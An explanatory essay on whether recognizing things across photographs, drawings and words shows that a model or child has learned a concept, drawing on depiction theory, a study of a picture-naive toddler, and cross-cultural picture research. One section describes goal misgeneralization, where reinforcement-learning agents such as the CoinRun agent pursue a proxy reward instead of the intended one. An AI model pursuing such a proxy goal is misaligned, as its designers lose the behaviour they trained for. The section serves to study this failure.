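# Does recognizing a thing in photographs, drawings and words show that a model has learned the concept?

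## The question and how evidence bears on it

Transfer across depictions means recognizing something in one kind of picture after learning it from another kind of picture or from the real object. Suppose engineers train an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, on thousands of photographs of dogs and other animals. They then show it a pencil sketch of a dog, without fur, colour or a lawn in the background, and the program outputs "dog". Whether this shows that the program has learned what a dog is, and not just what photographs of dogs look like, depends on what else could have produced the right answer and on what "learned what a dog is" means. Psychologists face the same question when an infant or a pigeon responds correctly to a drawing.

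### Terms

A depiction is a picture of a thing that a viewer can recognize by looking, such as a photograph, a cartoon or a line drawing. Depictions other than photographs are called renditions. The written word "dog" is not a depiction. Someone who can recognize a picture of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, will usually recognize a picture of a dog too, but knowing that the French word *chat* means cat doesn't help anyone understand *chien*. Schier (1986), in *A theory of depiction*, called this property of pictures natural generativity: after a first success, perhaps with some teaching, viewers can interpret new pictures of anything they can already recognize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017), which quotes the cat and dog example from the philosopher Richard Wollheim, notes that guitar tablature also seems to have natural generativity, even though it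 is a conventional notation. This property therefore separates pictures from words, though perhaps not from every conventional sign.

A viewer can identify what a picture shows (recognition) without understanding that the picture stands for a thing and is not itself that thing (reference). Zhu, Kilonzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Contextual Variability in Children's Early Understanding of Visual Media*, explain the difference with a photograph of a truck, which a viewer who grasps reference does not mistake for a very flat, small truck.

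A shortcut is a feature that gives right answers in training but is not the one the designers meant the model to use. If every dog in the training photographs stands on grass, then grass is a shortcut to "dog", and the training scores need not reveal it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain more generally that two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on the training data but give different outputs on other data. Which one training finds depends on chance and on inductive biases, the tendencies built into the architecture and the learning algorithm. The outputs can differ even on new data of the same kind as the training data, but the risk of a bad result grows under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. For a model trained only on photographs, a sketch is such a shift and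 is called "out of distribution".

"Concept" is the hardest of these words to define. On one philosophical view, concepts are abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example that having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. The philosopher Gareth Evans set a stricter standard in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the generality constraint, which requires that someone who has a concept be able to combine it freely with others in thought. Shea's *Concepts* (2024) illustrates this with two people. Anyone who has the concepts ANJI, BRYCE and LOVES can think that Anji loves Bryce or that Bryce loves Anji, and can put any other individual they have a concept of in either place. By this standard, much sorting involves no concept. Shea points out that English speakers hear a categorical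 difference between the sounds *r* and *l*, and can do so without any idea of those sounds that they could use in deliberate thought. Philosophers disagree about how much recombination to require; *The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's strong version of the constraint and for a weaker one.

Here, "concept" means the ability to sort instances of a kind correctly in varied conditions and to use that sorting in inference and action, because tests with sketches bear far more directly on abilities than on free recombination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the abilities view object that it can explain little about mental processes. For a classifier, the view leaves open how the network gets from the pencil lines to the label, and most rival explanations for a correct label concern that process.

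### Three claims in one word

"The system has learned dogs" can mean that the system recognizes dogs, producing the right label or picking the right match when given a picture of one. It can also mean that the system represents dogs as a kind it can reason about, as children do with animals. Keil found in 1989 that when children hear of a skunk that has taken on the look and behaviour of a cat, they reliably answer that it is still a skunk, whereas matching appearances would make it a cat. Shea cites this finding as evidence that people credit a kind with some hidden essential property. Finally, the sentence can mean that the system's behaviour aims at dogs, so that it seeks them out across the situations it meets. This meaning applies only to an agent, a system that chooses actions.

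Correctly labeling a sketch of a dog is direct evidence only that a model can recognize the dog. The model may be unable to use the fact that dogs are animals or that they bark. An agent with the same visual system might distinguish dogs from wolves without error but not change its behavior when it sees a dog.

### The likelihood ratio

How far should a correct label move someone towards the view that the system has the concept? Bayes' rule makes the answer depend on a ratio:

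P(transfer | concept) / P(transfer | no concept)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the system would succeed with the sketch if it had the concept, divided by the probability that it would succeed if it didn't. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If success was likely with or without the concept, the ratio is close to 1 and the result should barely change anyone's mind, however striking it looks.

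In an invented example, the prior probability that the program has the concept of a dog is 0.5, and P(transfer | concept) is 0.9. If the training pictures included many sketches of dogs, a program without the concept could have learned sketched dogs as a separate pattern, so let P(transfer | no concept) be 0.8. After a success, the probability that the program has the concept is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.53, so the engineers have learned almost nothing from the test. If training included no sketches, and P(transfer | no concept) is 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.9, even though the sketch and the label are the same.

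But removing the sketches does not by itself lower the figure to 0.1, because the model may still be able to reach the right label another way, such as by matching outlines. The table adds a middle case of this kind and shows what a failure would mean. All the numbers are invented.

| What the program had to go on | Chance of success without the concept | Ratio for a success | Probability of the concept after a success | Probability of the concept after a failure |
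|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches in training | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| No sketches, but outlines often suffice | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| No sketches, and outlines rarely suffice | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The last column assumes that a system with the concept would succeed nine times in ten, which is open to doubt. Schier grants that a newcomer to pictures cannot always interpret one at first sight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Dominic Lopes goes further and holds that competence with pictures is relative to a style, so a viewer needs the recognitional skills that go with that style. Someone who knows dogs well could then fail with a sketch in an unfamiliar manner. If P(transfer | concept) is only 0.5, a failure in the bottom row leaves the probability of the concept at about 0.36 instead of 0.10, so failures by inexperienced viewers are weaker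 evidence than the column implies.

Recognizing a hundred drawings in one style may be little more evidence of the concept than recognizing a handful. A program that recognizes one pencil drawing by matching outlines will probably recognize a hundred more the same way. We therefore can't multiply the likelihood ratio once for each picture, which would require the successes to be independent if the system lacked the concept. A test in a different style, chosen so that the outline no longer helps, may provide more evidence than all hundred drawings.

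The denominator of the ratio can also differ between people and machines on the same test. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make a related point, without using ratios, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a few exam questions can establish that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand in few and predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, and a good question catches the mistake. If a model can go wrong in ways no person does, it may pass the exam and still lack the concept. The researchers asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the tasks that required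 it to produce or edit an example. Much stronger models have replaced those seven, so the percentages are out of date. The reasoning also applies to sketches. A child who names a drawing of a dog nearly always knows what dogs are, but that does not establish how often the same is true of a network.

### Rival explanations

Four explanations compete with the concept whenever a person, an animal or a program recognizes a thing in a new kind of picture.

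- The system may have met the style before. Large image collections gathered from the web contain drawings as well as photographs, which is why the make-up of the training data matters so much for a model like CLIP, which links pictures to text.
- The old and new pictures may share a surface feature that does the work alone. Outline is the obvious candidate. On the theory of the philosopher John Hyman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the shape of a region on a picture's surface is identical to the outline that the depicted object presents from the implied point of view. If so, a photograph and a careful drawing of one dog from one angle have an outline in common, and a program that compares outlines will pass from one to the other with no further grasp of dogs.
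- Someone may have taught the link directly, by pairing the picture with a word or with the object. A boy raised without picture lessons is a valuable case for this reason.
- The viewer may mistake the picture for the thing. Infants of nine months grasp at photographs of toys, as Zhu and colleagues relate, curling their fingers as if to lift the toy off the page.

These rival explanations do not all cast doubt on the same conclusion. An infant who tries to pick up a pictured toy has recognized something, but may not understand that the picture stands for a toy. Even so, the grasping may not show confusion, because infants reach for pictures less than for real objects, and Zhu and colleagues note that some may know the difference and be unable to hold back. Relying on outline does not rule out having the concept, since people may also recognize dogs largely by shape. The useful test is one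 where a thing's shape does not match its kind, as with a curled-up dog or a loaf of bread baked in the shape of a dog.

Taught association can also take subtler forms than learning from flashcards. In one standard experiment, a researcher teaches a toddler a new word using only a picture of an unfamiliar object, then offers the picture and the object together and asks for the thing by name. If the child reaches for the object, many researchers take this as a sign that the child understands what pictures are for. Zhu and colleagues mention a more modest explanation from the psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky, that children may associate words with objects more strongly than with pictures. Both accounts predict that the child will reach for the object, so the result does little to show which is right.

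### When the aim is wrong

The claim about aims matters most in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes of its actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts capably after conditions change, but earns little reward because it now appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. The training reward, R, is the intended objective, and the other reward, R', is the behavioural objective. R' must match R closely in training and diverge from it afterwards, which makes it a proxy for R. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past the coin it was trained to collect. To distinguish such cases from incompetence, they ask whether the agent's path through the environment is more probable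 if it pursues some reward than if it follows an arbitrary policy with no goal.

Shah and colleagues give an example of one agent failing in both ways. They placed the agent in a three-dimensional world where it had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, crossing obstacles skilfully while collecting repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires only that the agent's behaviour fit a goal, not that the agent have an inner representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it.

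The two definitions of goal misgeneralization treat failures of recognition differently. Langosco and colleagues remark that an agent trained to reach a coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" somewhere else, and they still count its confident run to the wrong place as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. An agent whose visual system had never separated the coin from its surroundings, and could not quickly learn to, would not meet that condition, so they would class its failure as one of capability. Testing what an agent recognizes can therefore affect how its designers classify a failure and what they try to fix.

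It can also help them forecast the failure. Training alone often cannot settle which objective an agent has acquired. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a situation does not penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy. They prove that if the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible score, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere will pass as good enough. The learning algorithm is then in the same position as the engineers when the training set contained sketches, because the evidence fits both hypotheses about equally well. They liken goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning in classifiers,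 except that the shortcut is a reward function.

Predicting R' therefore requires evidence beyond the training score, and an obvious source is the distinctions the agent draws. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to use features that are simpler than the intended ones or that the model's inductive biases favour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, forecast an agent's choices in new environments from its training history and find that salient features drive those choices. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching dogs in a simulated park where every dog wears a red collar. If tests show that it responds to collars and ignores dogs without them, its designers can predict that it will run after a cat in a red collar. If it picks out dogs with and without collars, in photographs and in drawings, that prediction has much less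 support.

An agent that recognizes dogs may still pursue collars, because collars also led to reward. If an agent can recognize dogs, it is about as likely to recognize one in a sketch whether it pursues dogs or collars. The likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is therefore close to 1, and success with the sketch does little to distinguish them. To tell them apart, the designers have to put a dog and a red collar in different corners of the park and see which one the agent goes to.

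## A child who was never taught about pictures

The obvious way to rule out teaching as the explanation for transfer is to test someone who was never taught about pictures. *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962) describes a boy who learned his first words from toys and other solid objects. For 19 months, his parents never named a picture in his hearing. He then named outline drawings of things he knew.

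The two psychologists, who worked at Cornell University, wanted to test the belief that people have to learn to recognize things in pictures. The belief rested mainly on anecdotes about people in remote cultures who could not tell what a picture showed. A weaker version held that only line drawings require learning, because photographs look more like what they show. If so, outlines might be "a sort of assigned visual language", with no more natural connection to their objects than words have.

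### Nineteen months without picture lessons

Nearly all the boy's toys were one colour or had colours that marked real parts, such as a doll's face, hair and dress, so he had few objects with pictures on them. His parents generally kept pictures away from him, and they never told him what a picture showed or let him overhear it.

His parents could not keep pictures out of his sight entirely. A Japanese print hung in a room he often passed through, and billboards lined the highways the family drove on. Six times he came across a picture book, which his parents gently took away, or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food, which they normally removed or covered. He had a spinning top with elves on it, which he could play with only under strict supervision. His high chair had a decal of babies that he could see only while someone was putting him into the seat.

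By 19 months he was looking for pictures. He saw a horse on the television in the next room and excitedly cried "dog". At about the same time he squirmed round in his high chair, pointed to the decal and said "baby". His parents could not go on ignoring such remarks, so the regime ended and testing began at once. Hochberg and Brooks warn that the constant vigilance had been "a considerable chore" and that nobody should undertake such research lightly.

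### The cards and the judges

The boy was handed 21 pictures one at a time, on three-by-five-inch cards, and the session was tape-recorded. For all but one object, he saw an outline drawing before any photograph, so he could rely only on his experience with real objects to recognize the drawing. If he had seen the photographs first, he might have recognized a shoe in one and then applied the word to a drawing with the same outline.

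A toddler's speech is hard to make out, and a parent who can see the card is likely to hear the right word, so Hochberg and Brooks gave the recordings to two judges who had not been present. The judges first listened to the boy naming the solid objects, to get used to his pronunciation. They were then told which eight names might occur, in any order and with any number of repetitions, and separately worked out from his answers alone which objects the cards had shown. This was difficult because the tapes were full of chatter, and the researchers suspect that the judges sometimes heard "shoe" when the boy was saying "thank you" for the card. They attribute one wrong answer, his sister's name, to her walking into the room.

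Counting only the line drawings that both judges identified correctly, Hochberg and Brooks put the probability of a chance match at well under 0.01. Even a modest number of matches is enough for a result like this. In an invented case where the boy's words had nothing to do with the cards and all eight names were equally likely, each drawing would match by luck one time in eight, and five or more of ten drawings would match less than once in 200 tests. The low probability makes luck very unlikely, and because the judges were absent from the test, generous hearing by the parents can't explain the matches. The person handing over the cards could still have given a hint, and Hochberg and Brooks describe no precaution against this, though it is hard to imagine a hint that would make a 19-month-old say "key" without anyone saying it first.

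After this test the boy was given a large supply of picture books for a month. His parents still kept him from films and television, in case moving images taught him names or three-dimensional meanings for the still ones. They were also careful not to respond when he named pictures, which he did often. He was then tested on a second set of cards, which included two drawings of a stiff wire box, a toy he had encountered only during that month. He named the first drawing at once but was unsure about the second, a pattern the researchers would not have expected from adults. The order of the cards may explain his trouble with the second drawing, but the researchers also allow that children may organize the lines of a drawing differently from adults, so even a correct answer does not necessarily mean that the boy saw what an adult sees.

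### What the billboards could have taught him

To learn by association that a drawing means "car", a child has to see it while hearing the word or seeing a car. The boy heard no names for the pictures he saw by accident. Accidental pairings with objects are harder to exclude, since a billboard may well have shown a car beside a road full of cars, but such coincidences don't easily explain how he recognized pictures of shoes and keys. Hochberg and Brooks therefore think his accidental exposure to pictures does not matter much. They concede that a child who had never seen any picture, or who had seen fewer patterned surfaces, might have failed, though they think this improbable. Even then, they argue, the absence of any link between picture and object points to an "irreducible minimum of native ability".

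The billboards may still have taught him something, even without names. His visual system could have got used to lines on flat surfaces, and a child without that practice might need longer to see a shoe in a few strokes. Unlabelled drawings in a network's training data can make a style familiar, as the pictures the boy happened to see may have done for him. Drawings with captions, which web collections contain, also supply the answers.

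"Unlearned" in the study's title means only that the boy had not been taught about pictures. He had spent 19 months looking at solid things, and Hochberg and Brooks say that their result does not settle whether people are born able to perceive space. Recognizing objects in flat pictures could be a by-product of learning to see in three dimensions. *Where to draw the line?*, a paper on drawings of real-world scenes, calls the perception of line drawings innate in children. The boy's answers don't support that claim, because they leave open how much he had learned from everything else he saw.

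His cry of "dog" at a televised horse is as informative as his correct answers. Either his concept of a dog included horses, unlike an adult's, or he had no word for a horse and used the nearest one he had. Nobody tested him with a live horse, but if he would have called that "dog" as well, the error came from how he already used the word, not from the television. Transfer across depictions is therefore compatible with a concept that is wrong by adult standards, and a test made up only of dogs could not have shown whether his concept differed from an adult's.

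The boy's success refutes the claim that everyone must be taught to understand pictures, but one case can't show how many other children would succeed, at what age or with how many mistakes. The researchers had no comparison child raised with ordinary picture books, so they couldn't tell whether the lack of lessons had made him worse at recognizing pictures. The cards showed familiar things, and none showed an object shaped like a different kind of thing, such as a loaf of bread shaped like a dog. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* describes line drawings as universally recognized across cultures, ages and species. One boy's results can't establish that, so the claim has to rest on other evidence, including studies of infants and of adults who grew up with few pictures.

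### Convention, resemblance and recognition

The study entered a dispute about what makes a picture a picture of something. Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) made the most thorough case that the answer is convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman held that pictures and descriptions are equally arbitrary, and that a portrait denotes its sitter as a name denotes its bearer. Pictures differ from descriptions in the structure of the system they belong to. A letter stays the same letter in thick or thin ink, but any change in the thickness or colour of a drawn line may change what the drawing shows. Goodman also argued that resemblance cannot explain depiction, because a thing resembles itself perfectly without representing itself, and a copy of a painting looks more like the painting than like the landscape in it. On his account, realistic pictures are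 those in the system that the viewer's culture has made customary.

A boy with no customary system should then have found the cards baffling, but he didn't. Comparing him to children who pick up their first language without formal lessons is a weak defense of Goodman, because those children hear words while the things are in view, and the boy's parents had removed that kind of pairing. It is also hard to say what he would have had to pick up, because, as the encyclopedia points out, Goodman never gave an example of a rule that correlates pictorial symbols with objects.

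The boy's success doesn't refute Goodman's theory if the theory concerns something other than learning. Behrend (2022) argues that perceptual and conventional accounts of pictures may be meant to explain different things. Convention might help determine what counts as a picture of a car even if viewers need no instruction to see the car. But the result is evidence against the claim that viewers must learn the conventions of a pictorial system before they can interpret it. Flint Schier calls this claim a heresy in *Convention and realism*, a chapter of his 1986 book on pictures.

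Schier attributes that claim to Ernst Gombrich, the art historian who wrote *Art and Illusion* (1960), but Gombrich's position was less extreme than Goodman's. He compared looking at any picture to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. In both cases, the viewer tries out an interpretation and keeps it if it fits. He also denied that there is an "innocent eye", free of experience and habit. The boy's eye was not innocent in this sense, since he had long experience of shoes and cars, and he may well have been trying out interpretations based on that experience. His answers count only against the idea that the necessary experience must be of pictures.

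Resemblance theories account for the boy's success more easily. John Hyman's principle is that a picture shares an outline with what it depicts, which explains why an ellipse depicts a tilted coin better than a circle does. If the boy recognized real shoes partly by their outline, he could have recognized a drawn shoe the same way. The encyclopedia also describes Catharine Abell's version, in which the relevant resemblances depend on what the artist intended viewers to notice. That may be right about what determines a picture's content, but it is unlikely to be how a 19-month-old came to say "car".

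In 1954 the psychologist James Gibson defined a faithful picture as a surface that sends the eye the same light rays as the original scene. He assumed that where an artist departed from those rays, the viewer had to learn a code, as with words. This view fits the boy's success badly, because outline drawings depart from them a great deal. Gibson replaced the definition in an unpublished manuscript, *The Psychology of Representation* (1969). A picture now had to deliver some of the same information as the scene, through structure that stays constant when the light itself differs. He observed that a caricature can convey more truth about a person than a photograph. In another unpublished manuscript, *The Development of Graphic Activity in the Child* (1967), Gibson and Yonas cite the boy when they say that children get information from pictures very early, because their vision is already attuned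 to similar patterns in the world. Reading comes much later because the alphabet, unlike a picture, is a code.

Another psychologist, John Kennedy, made a similar argument about outlines, observing that drawn lines often match places where one surface in a scene ends or meets another. His 1975 article was titled "Drawings were discovered, not invented". Gibson's and Kennedy's accounts both predict the boy's success, though Gibson's term "information" is so broad that it would be hard to name a successful drawing that lacked it.

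Schier's natural generativity gives a more definite prediction. Once the boy had interpreted one picture, he should have been able to interpret others of familiar things without further instruction. His performance on the cards fits this prediction, and he needed even less help than *A theory of depiction* allows, since it accepts that the first interpretation may take some teaching and his took none. Holbo (2011), in *Picturing and Poe's Ligeia*, reads Schier's theory as in effect a repaired version of the resemblance theory. On Schier's account, a picture of a shoe is something that can trigger the viewer's ability to recognize shoes. Critics reply that this names the ability without explaining why ink on a card should trigger it.

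### Why lines work

Real objects have no lines round them. A shoe differs from the floor in lightness, colour or texture, and the boundary between them is where that property changes abruptly. A drawing marks the boundary with a dark line that has white on both sides. People nevertheless recognize drawings of scenes almost exactly as efficiently as photographs. According to *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment*, this is probably because drawings keep the curves and crossings of contours.

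The best-known explanation is that line drawings activate the cells that detect edges. Sayim and Cavanagh (2011), in *What Line Drawings Reveal About the Visual Brain*, note that many neurons in the first areas of the visual cortex respond to contours at a particular angle and not to uniform areas. These cells evolved to find the edges of things, but they respond just as well to lines. Further along the visual pathway, many cells respond the same way whether lightness, colour or texture marks the contour. A solid cube therefore produces activity along its edges and little in between, and a line drawing of the cube produces the same pattern. Brain imaging fits this account. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition for Natural Images* cites studies in which drawings and photographs engaged the same regions, and those regions represented the object's category in similar ways.

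Hochberg and Brooks had drawn much the same conclusion from the boy's behaviour. They inferred that people have an unlearned tendency to respond to features of lines on paper the way they have learned to respond to the same features at the edges of surfaces.

But a line drawing of every edge in a scene is usually unreadable, because shadows have edges too, and a line around a shadow looks like the border of an object. Artists leave such lines out. Sayim and Cavanagh admit that nobody knows where or how the visual system does the same, so their account is better at explaining why a well-chosen line works than at explaining which lines to choose.

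The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann proposed an answer to both questions. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, suggests that people see a line drawing as if it were an approximate but realistic image of a scene in special conditions. Imagine that every object is matt white and that the only light comes from the viewer's own position, like a headlight. The brightness I of a point on a surface is then

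I = n · (c − p) / ‖c − p‖

where p is the point, c is the position of the viewer and the light, and n is a vector of length one pointing straight out of the surface. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the viewer. It is 1 where the surface faces the viewer and 0 where the surface turns edge-on, just before it disappears from view.

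When a white ball is lit from the viewer's position and seen from far away, a point halfway from the centre to the rim has about 87% of full brightness. Brightness falls below 15% only in about the outermost hundredth of the radius. The image is a pale disc with a thin dark ring, and someone with a black pen would approximate it by drawing a circle. On more complex shapes, tracing the dark valleys of the image adds some lines inside the outline. Hertzmann cites a study in which artists drew three-dimensional models as faithfully as they could, and methods of this kind predicted most of their lines. A light at the viewer's position casts shadows only where the viewer cannot see them, which would also explain why artists leave out shadow borders.

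A white drawing on black paper helps to separate the two theories. If lines work purely as edges, reversing the tones should make little difference. But Hertzmann (2021), in *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception*, thinks such a drawing looks lit from the sides, with a glow like neon. He grants that edges are often the best predictor of where people draw lines, but argues that the realism hypothesis can also explain this.

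Boxes are harder for Hertzmann to explain. A cube in ordinary light has no thin dark lines where its faces meet, and he allows that viewers may have to learn to read the lines drawn there. He remarks that studies of untrained viewers, including that of Hochberg and Brooks, do not appear to have tested this. The boy's wire box did not test it, because its edges were thin lines of wire. Hertzmann even considers that people may learn to see all line drawings, and do so very quickly because drawings share so much with real scenes. The boy could have learned this way, since he grew up around billboards.

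### What a correct answer is worth when transfer comes free

On either explanation, anyone who can recognize a shoe by sight should also recognize a reasonable drawing of one. The boy's answers are strong evidence that he could recognize shoes and cars by shape alone, without colour, texture, depth or the feel of the object. They are much weaker evidence about whether he knew that cars carry people or that shoes come in pairs, because he could have recognized the drawings without knowing either.

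Suppose three children are shown a drawing of a car. The first recognizes cars and knows what they are for, the second recognizes cars but knows nothing else about them, and the third cannot recognize cars at all. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that they say "car" 90%, 85% and 12.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for that answer is 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06, between the first child and the second, and 0.9 / 0.125, or 7.2, between the first and the third. The answer is therefore good evidence that a child recognizes cars, but almost none about what else the child knows about them.

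A network that does well on photographs may still fail on drawings. Hertzmann's second hypothesis is that understanding drawings follows from understanding real images, and he tested it informally on a program that estimates how far away each part of a picture is, trained only on photographs and live-action video. Its estimates were plausible on some drawings, especially street scenes, and the best were comparable to its usual results on photographs. On many other drawings they were poor. A classifier that identifies dogs by their fur could not recognize one in a pencil outline, however well it did on photographs. If a classifier trained without drawings does label the outline correctly, its engineers learn that it can use shape, which they could have assumed of a sighted child but not of a classifier.

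## Infants and adults with little experience of pictures

The boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study named drawings without lessons, but missionaries and travellers in Africa had described adults who could not. Deregowski's *Pictorial Perception and Culture* (1972) collected some of their stories. Robert Laws, a Scottish missionary in what is now Malawi at the end of the nineteenth century, told people that a black-and-white picture showed an ox and a dog, and they looked at him as if he were lying. Laws pointed out the ox's horn and tail, and a boy found the dog's nose, eyes and ears. The older people saw the dog only after that. In the 1920s Mrs Donald Fraser, who taught health care, watched a woman work out the nose, mouth and eye of a head in profile and then ask where the other eye was. At a slide show, the people nearest the screen ran from a projected elephant, and the chief crept up to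 see whether it had a body behind the sheet.

Laws's audience had trouble recognizing anything, while the woman shown the profile recognized the parts of a face but found the viewpoint puzzling. The slide audience recognized the elephant instantly, and some of them doubted that it was only a picture. Psychologists have since studied all these difficulties in better-controlled experiments. In several of them, the viewers clearly knew the things shown, so the results help to estimate P(transfer | concept), the chance that someone who has the concept will succeed with a picture.

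### Recognizing an elephant and judging its distance

William Hudson, of the National Institute for Personnel Research in Johannesburg, devised the best-known test of how people interpret depth in pictures. One of his drawings shows a hunter with a spear, an antelope and a small elephant. A viewer who takes the elephant's small size as a sign that it is far away will say that the hunter is aiming at the antelope. Someone who ignores distance may say that the elephant is nearer to the hunter and that he is about to spear it. Hudson used three depth cues: the familiar sizes of things, near objects that overlap far ones, and lines that converge like the edges of a road. All but one of the drawings left out another powerful cue, the way bricks or pebbles look smaller as they recede.

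Testers in many parts of Africa asked viewers to name every object in a drawing before asking what the man was doing and what was closer to him. Both children and adults found the depth questions hard, at most levels of schooling. Naming the objects first separated recognition from depth perception, so a viewer could name the hunter, the antelope and the elephant correctly and still count as a "two-dimensional" perceiver. In another of Hudson's pictures, of a man climbing stairs, some viewers recognized the man but misread the foreshortening of his legs. Cole and Scribner (1974) report in *Culture and Thought* that African children who could not read thought he was maimed, with one leg shorter than the other.

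The psychologist John Kennedy thought Hudson's drawings were poor evidence even about depth. In a passage reproduced on the website Book Excerptise, he complains that the perceptual cues were weak and that many viewers seemed to answer by reasoning. Some argued that a man would not attack an elephant with a spear, so he must be after the antelope. Others told Hudson that the pictures were ambiguous. A viewer could therefore reason his way to the right answer without seeing any depth, or see the depth and still give the wrong answer because he thinks hunters do go after elephants.

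Richard Gregory designed an optical device that avoids this problem. The viewer sees the drawing with one eye and a small spot of light with both, and moves the light until it seems to lie at the same depth as a chosen figure. According to Deregowski, people who saw depth in Hudson's test set the light farther away for the elephant than for the hunter. Unskilled African workers, most of whom did not see depth in the test, set it at the same distance for every figure. The two groups therefore differed in what they saw, not just in how they answered questions. But this difference appeared only with a drawing that combined overlap with familiar size. When size was the only cue, neither group set the light farther away for the elephant, which supports Kennedy's complaint about weak cues.

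The same person could also pass one test of depth and fail another. Zambian schoolboys and unskilled workers looked at a drawing of two squares joined by a rod and built what they saw from sticks and clay. Many of those whom Hudson's test had classed as two-dimensional perceivers built three-dimensional models. Cole and Scribner conclude that psychologists can't divide people into those who see depth in pictures and those who don't, because whether someone sees depth depends on the picture and perhaps on the task.

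The failure also doesn't last if someone teaches the convention. Dawson chose 24 young Temne mine apprentices who had given two-dimensional answers and divided them into two matched groups. One group spent eight hours learning to draw with depth cues. Three months later, that group used depth cues significantly better than the other, on new pictures as well as the old ones. Cole and Scribner warn that a single training study in one population is weak evidence. Still, the apprentices must have understood distance before the course, or they could hardly have found their way about, so the lessons taught them how drawings show it.

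Children who misjudged the geometry of a picture could still reason about its contents. Deregowski photographed a toy hunter aiming at a buffalo, then removed that buffalo, left another one elsewhere and photographed the scene again. He asked 11-year-olds in Lusaka to place the toy hunter exactly as the photograph showed him. What made sense as a hunting scene tended to influence how they turned him more than the camera angle did. These placements were inaccurate copies, but they depended on recognizing the hunter and the buffalo and knowing what hunters do.

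### Animals printed on cloth

In 1972, Deregowski, Muldrow and Muldrow tested whether the Me'en of south-western Ethiopia, who had very little contact with pictures, could recognize what pictures show. Coggle's *Pictorial representation in a remote Ethiopian population*, a student's summary of the study, lists 41 participants, 33 from the lowlands and 8 from the highlands. About half were boys and girls, and the rest were men and women. The researchers printed the pictures on coarse, whitish cloth, a material the Me'en knew. Each person saw a standing buck, then a running leopard, then a hunting scene like Hudson's, and answered open questions such as "What do you see?" from an interviewer familiar with the language.

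The Me'en recognized the clearly drawn animals, but gradually and with some effort, and the task seemed to distress some of them. Many reported a zebra in one of the pictures, and some had difficulty identifying a tree. Their answers also tended to differ depending on whether the cloth hung upright or lay on the ground. If the interviewers had allowed only a few seconds for each picture, they might have recorded many failures by people who knew the animals and could recognize them given more time.

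Familiarity with the animal also mattered. The lowlanders and highlanders gave somewhat different answers, perhaps because the lowlanders knew some of the animals better. Deregowski describes a clearer comparison, in which adults from a remote African village matched pictures to toy animals. They rarely chose the wrong toy for a lion, but were likely to choose at random for a photograph of a kangaroo. Their failures with the kangaroo do reflect a missing concept, and their success with the lion shows that inexperience with pictures wasn't the cause. He adds that these villagers were less isolated than the people in the missionaries' stories, so the result doesn't rule out that people elsewhere couldn't understand pictures at all.

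### Seeing a monkey in black and white patches

Photographs and clear drawings may be too easy to recognize to show what experience with pictures adds. Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014) used two-tone images, made by blurring a photograph and turning every part either black or white, in *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*. To most people, a two-tone image of a monkey looks like scattered blotches. But once American adults have seen the original photograph, they can usually see the monkey in the two-tone image without trying.

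The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in a remote part of the Amazon who have no writing, maps or representational art. The researchers tested nine Pirahã adults and eight students and staff at Stanford University on ten two-tone images of animals and people from the Pirahã's surroundings. In each trial, the viewer first saw the two-tone image alone and had to point to an eye or a person in it. If the viewer failed, the experimenter showed the matching photograph alone and asked again. The experimenter then put the two side by side, pointed back and forth between them while saying the Pirahã word for "same", and asked the viewer to find the eye or person in the two-tone image.

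| Task | Pirahã adults | Stanford adults |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up pictures, not two-tone | 88.9% | 100% |
| Two-tone image alone | 22.5% | 72.5% |
| Photograph alone | 90.3% | 100% |
| Two-tone image beside its photograph, after failing at first | 31.6% | 100% |

The last row includes only trials in which the viewer had found the target in the photograph. Two of the nine Pirahã never found the target in a two-tone image they had missed at first, and the most successful found it 60% of the time.

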